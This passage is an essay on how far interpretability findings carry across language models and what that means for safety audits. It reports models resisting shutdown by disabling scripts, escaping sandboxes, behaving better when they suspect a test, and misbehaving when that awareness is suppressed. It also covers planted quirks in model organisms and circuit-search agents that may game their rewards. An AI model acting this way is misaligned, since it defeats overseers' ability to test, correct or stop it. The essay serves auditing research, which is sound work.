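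Time spent on a second model can also lead to new findings. The second model here, Qwen, has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and the lens showed these at the ends of ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of verse. Suppressing them made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or a line of a poem. Nanda calls this result preliminary. He suspects that English-centred models have similar representations, which the lens cannot display because it only finds concepts that match a single token. If he is right, studying Qwen revealed a kind of representation that the same tool would have missed in Claude.

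### How much work another model takes

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic estimate that a trained person needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture in an attribution graph. Only about a quarter of their prompts gave satisfying results, so ten good case studies might require about 40 graphs. Reading them would take 40 to 80 hours if the failures take as long as the successes. At the same rate, three more models would add 120 to 240 hours, or three to six working weeks. These figures exclude validation experiments and the work of obtaining a transcoder for each model.

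Nanda found that the Jacobian lens took much less work and computing power to transfer. An AI coding agent could largely reproduce it from the paper, and it worked almost as well with 10 prompts as with 1,000. On an open model with 397 billion parameters, a four-prompt version took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. But his team had to write new test questions to suit Qwen's abilities, and he recommends checking the agent's work.

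A simple formula shows why authors and reviewers can form such different impressions of a request. If the first study takes time $F$, and a share $r$ of that work carries over to each new model, then studying $k$ more models brings the total to

$$T = F + k(1-r)F$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a circuit study done by hand takes six months and that half of the work carries over to each additional model. Three more models then take nine months, for a total of 15. In those nine months the researcher could have finished one new study and half of another. If automated circuit discovery raises the share that carries over to 90%, the three models take 1.8 months, or about 18 days each. Eighteen days is still longer than the whole NeurIPS discussion period in 2026, though one extra model would just about fit into the three weeks that ICLR allowed.

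A share of 90% is plausible for finding circuits but less so for explaining them. Tigges and colleagues, for example, automated the search for circuits in every model, but they worked out the indirect object algorithm in only one and tested it in the others. This saved a lot of work because the models were similar enough to share an explanation. If one had used a different algorithm, the explanation would have failed the test, and someone would have had to work out the new algorithm largely from scratch.

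### Publishing on a laboratory's own site

Anthropic published both studies on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for its interpretability research. The site's founders say they publish there because interpretability benefits from interactive articles, which they would previously have submitted to Distill, an online journal that had gone on hiatus. The Haiku study makes good use of this format by letting readers explore the graphs behind its simplified diagrams.

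Publishing there also frees authors from conference deadlines, page limits and requests for further models. They can present a dozen case studies at length and leave universality as an open question. But no independent chair can require them to tone down a claim, as the ICLR chairs did with the indirect object paper. They can still get criticism. Lindsey and colleagues thank 35 people who read an early version of the Haiku study, including researchers at other organisations. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic in May and June 2026, and the study changed partly in response. For example, the researchers added an analysis of ambiguous inputs, which bears on the theory's prediction that a thought either enters the workspace or does not.

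This review was more thorough than many conference reviews, and readers can see the experts' signed comments. But Anthropic chose the experts and could have published regardless of what they said. Conference reviewers can be careless, but authors don't choose them, and a critical reviewer can hold up a paper until its authors fix the problem. Olsson and colleagues published their 2022 study of induction heads on the same site, where no conference reviewer could insist on the few-shot tests that later made the heads seem less important.

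Researchers at a well-known laboratory can reach a large audience without a conference, but doctoral students and others who need accepted papers for their careers usually have less choice about submitting to one. The demand for more models may therefore be hardest on people with little computing power, while those who can study the most capable models can ignore it.

### Tasks that every model can do

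Researchers can only compare models on tasks that all the models can perform, which may steer them towards studying simple behaviours. Consistent with this, the comparative studies by Tigges, Venkatesh, Xu, He and their colleagues all used the indirect object task, and their other tasks included continuing sequences and recalling well-known facts. Lindsey and colleagues, who studied one much more capable model, could investigate medical diagnosis, refusals of harmful requests and a version of the model that its developers had trained to pursue a hidden goal.

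Restricting a study to shared tasks can also change what researchers find in an individual model. In Venkatesh's experiments, factual recall in Pythia-6.9B seemed to depend on far more heads when he used only the facts that all three Pythia models knew. Someone who saw only those results would have a very different view of how that model stores knowledge.

None of this shows that reviewers caused the pattern. Researchers might choose small open models and the indirect object task even if nobody asked for more models, because small open models are cheap to run and the task has a published circuit to compare against. Wang and colleagues, who were planning a detailed study of only one model, chose the task largely because it looked easy to interpret. Comparing the tasks in first submissions with those in the final papers, or asking researchers which projects they had dropped, would give better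 evidence.

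## When the question is whether one deployed model is safe

A company about to release a model needs to know how that model will behave, including on tasks that no other model can do. Safety researchers use interpretability to audit such models. They also want to develop auditing methods that work on any model and to warn people about dangers that language models may share. To audit one model, they need varied inputs. To test an auditing method, they need trials on many models with known faults, and to support a general warning, they need a sample of models.

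### Why testers look inside

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he wants an audit that works like a brain scan for the most advanced models and would probably reveal any tendency to deceive people or seek power, along with many other problems. The result would be a claim about one set of weights. Evidence from another model, such as Llama, would hardly affect that claim, but new kinds of input could overturn it, and people will use the model in situations its testers never tried.

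Tests of behaviour leave plenty of room for surprises. If a model behaves well in all of $n$ scenarios, drawn at random from those it will meet in use, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model passes 100 test scenarios without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 scenarios without a failure. Real test scenarios also aren't a random sample of the situations a model meets in deployment, because testers write them, and a model that recognises them as tests may behave better than it otherwise would.

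### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the awareness of being tested

Anthropic looked for this recognition inside one of its models in 2025. Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a long section on the model's internals. The tests included 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios where the model could benefit from acting unethically, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct before an inspection. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

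The researchers first asked what had changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, and used it to compare an early snapshot of the model with the final one. The feature whose activity grew most on the honeypots was one for fake or suspicious content. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and AI safety discussions also became more active on tests of misbehaviour. The activity of these features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

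They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model by changing the logits:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 and a token's logit rose from 1 in the old model to 2 in the new one, the amplified logit is 3. The amplified model's answers mentioned tests more often than Sonnet 4.5's did, and often earlier. In one scenario that Sonnet 4.5 had apparently treated as real, the amplified model wrote that someone had designed it.

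Neither comparison shows that the awareness affects how the model behaves. To find out, the researchers suppressed it by pushing the model's activations away from ten features and four other directions, one at a time, while the model worked through the honeypots. They found one of the four other directions by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

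| Condition | Honeypots with misconduct |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, one of ten random features suppressed | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, a test-awareness direction suppressed | Mostly 0% to 5%, at most 8% to 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unaltered | About 11% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. The random features are an important control because they make it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have caused the misconduct. In longer audits, suppressing the feature for suspicious content led the model to train on user data marked "do not use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

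Other models appear in this analysis only as a baseline. Sonnet 4.5 was no worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4 (11%), even with its awareness suppressed. This comparison does not show whether Sonnet 4 has the same features, but Anthropic did not need to know that to decide about Sonnet 4.5.

The limits that Anthropic reports mostly concern Sonnet 4.5 itself. The researchers do not know the mechanism, and they note that awareness of a test might remind the model of its principles. They set the strength of the suppression by trial and error. Without any interference, the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. The researchers had to run that check on the earlier snapshot because the final model almost always mentioned the test, so the result is strictly about a different model instance from the one Anthropic released.

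The alignment evaluations also used a narrow range of inputs, with no images and no conversations in other languages. Anthropic adds that even perfectly understanding how the model behaves in contrived tests would not give enough confidence about real use, and it calls for more realistic tests. A reviewer of this audit would have had little reason to ask for a second model, but could reasonably have asked for tests in other languages.

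### The same question in later models

Anthropic has continued to study test awareness in new models. It ran suppression experiments on Claude Opus 4.6, using evaluations that included tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. According to one account of the April 2026 system card for Opus 4.7, suppressing the awareness increased deceptive behaviour more in that model than in any earlier one. Anthropic described this as moderately concerning but released the model.

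Measuring this awareness has not become easier. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than its recent predecessors did, but an automated auditing tool gave the opposite result. Anthropic appeared confident that the tool was wrong. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, an outside critique, argues that the card still underestimates the awareness. It also objects that most of the automated evaluators came from the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect only shared assumptions. An audit of one model can therefore need judges from several model families.

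Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest model in November 2026 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company lists interpretability among the four sources of evidence it relies on, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

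### Trusting the audit method

With Sonnet 4.5, nobody knew the right answer in advance. To test an auditing method against a known answer, researchers train a fault into a model. They call the result a model organism, a term Wang and colleagues had used in its biological sense for GPT-2 small.

Amodei describes an early trial of this kind, in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. The result was encouraging, but it came from a single model organism, and later work suggests that a different one could have given a different result.

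Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how far such results depend on how researchers plant the fault. They used harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a fixation on submarines in conversations about the military. An earlier version, which they summarised in a post of the same name, covered 54 organisms. The current version covers 61, based on two models with about a billion parameters each, and 96 more that learned a quirk by imitating another organism's output.

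The researchers trained the original organisms in seven ways. In the most realistic, they mixed examples of the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's normal post-training, and these examples made up less than 2.5% of that data. The other six added a separate round of training at the end, using conversations that showed the quirk, documents that described it, or pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers used each of these three kinds of data with and without unrelated data mixed in.

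A quirk might be easier for a tool to find just because the organism shows it more often, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted training until all organisms with a given quirk showed it at about the same rate. They then tried four tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and the Jacobian lens from Anthropic's global workspace study.

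| How the organism acquired its quirk | Average accuracy of the activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Imitating a trained organism, all methods | 16.3% |
| Direct training mixed into normal post-training | 10.8% |
| Imitating an organism trained separately on answer pairs | 6.0% |

A developer who tested the oracles only on the easiest organisms would have far too much confidence in them. This is hard to correct for because the training method that made one quirk easiest to find was often not the one that made another quirk easiest to find, or the same quirk in the other base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier work had recommended to make organisms harder, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

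The order of the training data, by contrast, hardly mattered. The researchers retrained the cake organisms with two other orders and got nearly the same scores. A reviewer who asked for more seeds would have received three nearly identical results and might have concluded that the finding was robust, even though organisms built by other methods would have shown that it was not. However, the researchers had the resources to repeat only the cake organisms, on which the tools already did poorly.

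Szablewski and colleagues advise benchmark developers to use many construction methods and not to treat a result from any one model organism as meaningful. The quirks they study are harmless and their models are small, so the oracles might do better or worse on deception in a large model.

Part of the variation may come from damage during training. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 organisms from the same collection and found that some had lost general abilities while acquiring their quirk. One kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens, which reads likely words directly from a model's intermediate activations, recovered quirks better from organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Such damage can make a tool look worse than it is, although training on a narrow dataset can also leave an obvious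 trace in the activations that makes the tool look better than it is.

Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest repairing an organism by averaging its weights with those of the original model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

A $q$ of 1 keeps the full quirk and all the damage, and a $q$ of 0 removes both. A value in between may keep most of the quirk with less of the damage.

Testing on more model organisms helps only if they resemble the models that people will audit. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes a project to build a varied collection of deceptive models and test detection methods on them. The organiser concluded that the organisms were too artificial for the results to apply even to current models, let alone more powerful ones. Results from ten unrealistic organisms could mislead a developer more than results from one, because they would seem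 to confirm one another.

### Warning people about models in general

Results from one model are enough to show that something can happen. After the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, researchers can't assume that a model would behave just as well in a test if it didn't recognise the test. Showing that models generally behave this way requires results from several developers, because one company's models share much of their training.

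Studies of behaviour already cover several models at once, partly because they need no access to a model's internals. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a monthly summary of research, reports an experiment in which several leading models resisted being shut down before they had finished a task. Some disabled the shutdown script 89% of the time. A rate measured on only one of those models could have been badly wrong for the others. Interpretability researchers find it harder to study several leading models because they cannot access the internals of most of them.

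However, the sample doesn't have to be representative. If regulators are worried about the models people use, a finding about one very popular model may justify action whether or not it holds for other models. The warning should then name that model.

### Whether one interpretable model would be enough

Some researchers doubt that breadth matters much for safety even in the long run. A writer on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argues that the hard step is understanding any model that produces fluent language. Nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that does what GPT-2 does, so the first full explanation would be a breakthrough. Explaining a second model would then be much easier. On this view, researchers should not worry if their methods work on only one architecture.

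Someone replying in the same discussion goes further, arguing that people need to understand only one model as capable as GPT-4, provided they have a good enough case for using it instead of the others. Universality would then hardly matter for safety, because nobody would have to transfer the explanation to another model.

The explanation must meet a high standard for this argument to work, because even one that scores well can leave out everything that distinguishes a large model from a small one. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue among researchers, one participant estimates that an explanation which accounts for less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, describes something no better than GPT-3.5. Another replies that the two models probably differ in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly,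 but accepts that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would require explaining something like 99.9% of its performance.

Researchers are a long way from that. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the list covered at most about 3% of them. A partial list can still reveal a problem, as it did in Sonnet 4.5, but it cannot show that there are no others.

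The other difficulty is getting people to use the model that researchers understand, because companies would have to pass up more capable models until someone had explained one of those too. Another critic in the LessWrong discussion worried that future systems might not be language models, so understanding a language model would help less than expected.

### How long an analysis stays useful

Models do not stay at the frontier for long. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the median time a model spends at the top of its capabilities index is about seven weeks. Anthropic's releases that autumn kept a similar pace. The company published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. Mythos 5.2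 followed on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

If a thorough analysis takes six months, the leading model will have changed three or four times before the analysis is finished. To finish each update within seven weeks, researchers would have to reuse about 73% of the work. Olah and colleagues foresaw this problem when they wrote that, without universality, researchers could only study a few important models and hope they stopped changing.

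A model can stay in use after it loses the top position, though. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. When these safeguards block a request, Anthropic has an older model answer it, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. An analysis of Opus 4.8 is therefore still relevant to Anthropic's newest product, and an audit of Fable's own weights would cover only some of the responses its users receive.

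Some of the researchers' tools still work after small changes to a model. Anthropic trained the sparse autoencoder for Sonnet 4.5 on one snapshot and found that it worked about as well on others from the same post-training. That result is weak evidence about the next model, which may differ much more. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, reports that the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The general procedure has carried over better than the tools, since Anthropic could suppress test awareness in successive models. Tigges and colleagues found something similar in Pythia, where attention heads changed roles during training but the algorithm stayed much the same.

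Measurements of behaviour can go out of date very quickly. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to confine a program. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
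|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anyone who applied the Mythos 5.1 figure to its successor ten weeks later would have overestimated the rate almost sevenfold. The drop may be a real improvement, or Mythos 5.2 may have behaved better because it more often suspected it was being tested. Suppressing its awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would help separate these explanations, but the experiment would have to be run on Mythos 5.2 itself.

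An old model can also serve as a reference for a new one. In the experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, the tools usually worked best when they could compare an organism with the model it came from, and Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4 for the same reason. In the experiments, though, the original model was known not to have the organism's quirk, and researchers have no such assurance about Sonnet 4. If it shared a fault with Sonnet 4.5, comparing the two might not reveal it, and researchers would have to find it by studying one of them directly.

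## Study designs that combine depth and breadth

Researchers who have explained one network in detail can respond to a request for more models without repeating the whole study. The easiest option is to limit the claim to the models and inputs they tested. To support a wider claim, they can test a single prediction in other models, automate part of the analysis, or leave the wider tests to others.

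### One finding at four strengths

A hypothetical study of Pythia-160M examines how the model closes an open bracket, round or square, with the right kind. The researchers find three attention heads that carry the type of the open bracket forward to the point where the model closes it. When they patch these heads' outputs from a prompt with a square bracket into a prompt with a round one, the model writes "]" instead of ")".

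| Wording | Experiment it requires |
|---|---|
| In this copy of Pythia-160M, three heads carry the bracket type | Patching and ablation in this model, on varied prose and code |
| Pythia-160M learns heads that carry the bracket type | The same test in copies trained from other seeds |
| Pythia models learn such heads | The test at several sizes, with several seeds at each size if possible |
| Language models learn such heads | The test in many families with different designs and training text |

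The number of heads appears only in the narrowest wording, because sibling models can need different numbers of heads for the same task.

The claim about Pythia-160M in general is practical to test, because van der Wal and colleagues released nine more training runs of that model. If the test worked in all nine, the 95% lower bound on the share of such runs with the heads would be 72%. One failure would lower the bound to 57%. The claim about language models in general is much harder to support, because nobody can draw a random sample of them. Researchers who have tested six families can instead limit the claim to "in all six families we tested".

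Narrowing a claim to the model studied requires no new experiments, though reviewers may find the result less interesting. The narrower claim can still overstate what the evidence shows about causes. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the causal evidence they need. If researchers can predict the bracket type from the heads' activations, they have shown a correlation. If changing the activations changes the closing bracket, they have shown that the intervention has an average effect on the prompts they tried. Neither result shows that these heads are the only bracket circuit, because other heads might be able to do the same job.

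In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. This estimate is rough because language models did the annotation and the result depends on how strongly one reads common verbs such as "encodes".

Small changes in the wording of a claim can also greatly change how much work an experiment takes. As He and colleagues point out, researchers can show that three heads are enough by finding one set of three that works. To show that no smaller set is enough, they have to rule out every smaller set, which with 14 candidate heads means 14 single heads and 91 pairs. The number of trials needed to certify a circuit also grows with the inverse square of the gap between its score and the pass mark, so certifying a circuit that passes by one percentage point takes about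 100 times as many trials as certifying one that passes by ten.

*FlyHack* (2026), a study of neural networks whose wiring follows a map of the fly's visual system, recommends stating which model family, intervention, circuit representation, and trained solution a claim holds for. Specifying the trained solution matters even when the wiring is fixed, because the circuits in that study varied between trained copies.

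### Testing one prediction in other models

A full analysis of one model can yield a prediction that is quick to test in others. The prediction should describe what the components do, not where they are, and it should fail if a rival explanation is true. Researchers should also choose the search procedure and the threshold for a match before they look at the other models, so that they cannot adjust either to produce a match.

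Wang and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small mainly tracks the position of the repeated name. This is a good finding to test in related models. If a related model uses the same algorithm, reversing the position information should make it prefer the wrong person, and reversing the name information should not. A model that tracked the name itself would give the opposite result.

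*Start Making Sense(s)* used this kind of design to study how attention heads help a model distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. Most of the analysis covered Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, but the researchers repeated their main measurements in nine other training runs of the smaller model, at all 154 saved stages of training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that the layers of the most important heads varied from seed to seed. A claim based on one run about which layers contain these heads would therefore have been wrong for some of the others.

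The choice of comparison models determines what a failure can mean. For the bracket study, a researcher might choose these:

| Models | What varies |
|---|---|
| Nine other runs of Pythia-160M | Seed |
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Size |
| Two small models trained for the purpose, with and without grouped-query attention | Attention design |
| OLMo 2 1B | Design, training text and training procedure together |

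Suppose the test works in all the Pythia-160M runs but fails in the standard Pythia-410M. The cause could be the larger size or an accident of that run. The researcher can check the nine extra runs of Pythia-410M, and if most of them fail too, size is the better explanation. Above 410 million parameters, the suite has only one run per size, so the same failure would remain ambiguous.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten Pythia-410M runs had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. If a circuit is missing from either run, that might only reflect disrupted training. One solution is to set a rule for excluding such runs. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), for example, left out any Pythia run whose loss on recent text was more than 0.01 nats per byte above the suite's median. The researcher should choose the rule before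 running the test, because a rule chosen afterwards could be used to discard failures to replicate.

This design takes far less time than several full studies. If the original analysis took six months and each check takes three days, checking twelve more models adds about seven working weeks. However, a model can pass the check for a different reason. A network that identified the open bracket by another method might still switch to "]" after patching, just as the clock and pizza networks both give the right sum. The check then supports a claim about what the heads do, but not about the algorithm behind it.

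### Suites of open models

These comparisons depend on suites of models that differ in known ways. The extra Pythia runs cover five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues released about 7,000 checkpoints (copies of the weights at different stages of training) from these runs. Each run has one checkpoint from before training starts, several from the first 1,000 steps, and one every 1,000 steps after that.

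In the suite, models of the same size trained with different seeds reached similar accuracy on two sets of science questions, but their individual answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the training batches, so these runs cannot show which of the two causes such differences.

Small models are also limited in what they can do. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) excluded Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed poorly, and only one of the five Pythia sizes with extra seeds meets that cutoff. The Delphi suite may offer a larger option. It appears to include three runs of a model with about 9.7 billion parameters, according to *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*.

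Researchers can use *DataDecide* (2025) to vary only the training text. It is a suite of models trained on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Its developers built it because existing models from different sources differ in data, optimizer and design at once. A researcher could test the bracket prediction in two DataDecide models of the same size, one trained on much more code than the other.

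OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, offers larger models but is better suited to studying training than to comparing random seeds. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter version because it was, to the authors' knowledge, the best open model under 10 billion parameters with enough saved checkpoints. The study analysed ten checkpoints, from one billion to about four trillion training tokens, then checked the results in two Pythia models. It compared models with brain recordings rather than tracing circuits, but the same design would work for circuit tracing.

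The OLMo 2 models, which range from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, were free to download in October 2026. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists versions from before and after each main stage of post-training, so researchers can check whether a circuit remains when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the successor to OLMo 2, which the developers released with every training stage, checkpoint and piece of data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similarly open mixture-of-experts model, which uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. Researchers could compare it with an OLMo model to test whether a circuit appears in very different designs, but the two models also differ in data and training.

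### Automated discovery and repeated errors

Automated circuit discovery, which Makou, Tigges and their colleagues used, reduces the work of analysing each additional model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit, combines several steps of this work, from finding a circuit to using it to modify the model. Its developers tested it on several model families but did not measure whether its interventions work reliably across seeds.

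A program can also find a circuit that scores well without reflecting what the model does. *MechRL* (2026) describes agents that search for circuits and receive a reward for faithful ones. Because the agents may learn to exploit the reward, the researchers added three checks:

- **Recovery:** the circuit should contain the components that people found by hand.
- **Necessity:** ablating the circuit in the full model should destroy the behaviour.
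- **Specificity:** a random circuit of the same size should not work.

The recovery check requires a published circuit. New models usually don't have one, so researchers who use automation to study more models lose one of their safeguards.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper, formally tested whether six known circuits preserve the behaviour they are meant to explain, whether the behaviour depends on them, and whether all their parts are necessary. Circuits built into a network by hand met these criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees. A program that assumes a small, self-contained circuit may therefore produce an explanation that is tidier than the real mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that circuits are not the only possible form of explanation. In the 1990s, researchers described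 some recurrent networks as machines that move between a limited number of states, and a circuit search would not reveal that such a description fitted better.

The most serious objection to automated breadth is that one method can make the same mistake in every model. Suppose there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that a tool is faulty and reports a match whatever the model contains. If the tool works, each model has the circuit with probability $p$. The probability of $n$ matches in a row is

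$$P = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,p^n$$

If only half of all models have the circuit, a reliable tool would report ten matches in a row about 0.1% of the time. If there is a 10% chance that the tool is faulty and reports a match in every model, the probability of ten matches rises to about 10%, and adding models cannot bring it below that. After ten matches, the researcher would learn more from testing the tool than from adding models.

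Cross-layer transcoders can introduce shortcuts. Researchers can use the open circuit-tracing tools on several models for which someone has trained a transcoder, but agreement among the resulting graphs could come partly from the transcoders. The usual scores don't show whether it does. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) examines ten papers, including Wang and colleagues' study and one on automated discovery, and argues that common validation scores do not test the assumptions behind causal claims.

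A simple control is to test the tool on an untrained network, which the Pythia suite provides for every training run. If the tool produces an equally convincing explanation of that network, its results for trained models are suspect. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders, like saliency maps, have given plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A stronger check is to analyse one of the comparison models by hand, or with a method that relies on different assumptions.

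The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, helps researchers choose a method by comparing methods on shared tasks and models. It ranks them separately for finding circuits and for finding where a model represents a particular variable. A high rank is a good reason to try a method on a new model, but it does not show that the method will work there.

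### Confirming a mechanism during training

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to treat a finished model as one point in a training process. They note that most circuit studies cover a single model, often at a single checkpoint, and so cannot explain why the circuit formed. An explanation of the training process would apply to every model it produces. Like Trott, they think a general explanation should not depend on which numbered component performs a function.

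Changing the training process can provide stronger evidence than observing additional finished models. Biderman and colleagues describe a study in which language models suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improved. The researchers altered the timing of this representation and confirmed that it led to the improvement. In another study, researchers trained hundreds of small models and linked particular attention patterns to how the models behaved on unfamiliar inputs.

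Looking at training can also show that a striking structure is unimportant. Some neurons in image-recognition networks respond to only one class of object, which made them seem promising for interpretation. Researchers later found that these neurons harm performance and explained them as remnants of an early stage of training. Someone who studied only finished networks could have found the same neurons in many of them without learning this.

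Biderman and colleagues consider induction heads a success for their approach because researchers have confirmed the heads' link to in-context learning throughout training and in different settings. But tracking a model through training helps little if researchers measure the wrong ability, and Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning did not capture few-shot learning.

The approach is also expensive when researchers have to retrain models, and outsiders cannot use it on models whose developers keep the checkpoints private. Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining one model's behaviour on one input is useful to companies that need to check a product, but they argue that such explanations do not amount to a science of how models come to behave as they do.

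### Leaving breadth to other papers

Researchers who publish a case study can also leave the wider tests to others. This has worked before, though slowly. Chughtai and colleagues' 2023 study of small networks and a 2024 study by another group reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism, and both passed peer review. In 2025, a third group showed that both were partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use this case to argue that readers need a better way to check claims before such follow-up work appears.

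Venues accept replications, but a plain confirmation that a circuit exists in one more model may not qualify for TMLR's reproduction certification or as a NeurIPS Negative Results paper. Other journals specialise in reproductions or negative results, but Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can keep discussing and correcting a finding. It would host replications, failed experiments and partial results that are too small for a paper. They also mention Second Look Research, a group that aims to publish open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies.

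A platform would make replications easier to report, but someone would still have to run them, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would be of little use without active participants. Until a replication appears, readers may treat the original finding as more general than it is. The original researchers can make replication easier by releasing their code and prompts and stating a prediction that others can test.

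A grading scheme could help replicators decide which findings to check. Mechanistic Validity, a website last updated in May 2026, sorts claims about circuits into five grades, from "proposed" to "validated (within scope)". It lists no authors or institution, and its *Verdicts* page puts the greater-than and copy suppression circuits one grade higher than its *Case Studies* page does. The site also says that nobody knows whether the indirect object circuit exists in Pythia, although Tigges and colleagues had published evidence of a similar one in 2024. Its grades therefore carry little authority, but its criteria are still useful as a checklist.

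The scheme separates the strength of the evidence from the number of models. A claim about one model can receive the highest grade if the explanation is complete and researchers have tested the limits of its scope. The site's example is a small network that does modular addition. For the second-highest grade, researchers can test either new kinds of prompt or another size of model in the same family.

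Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the indirect object circuit "causally suggestive", the second-lowest grade. It lists the lack of tests in other model families as a weakness, but it also identifies a gap that researchers could fill using GPT-2 small alone. They could ablate the circuit's 26 heads and measure whether the model gets worse at unrelated tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. If it does, the heads may handle language in general rather than this task specifically.
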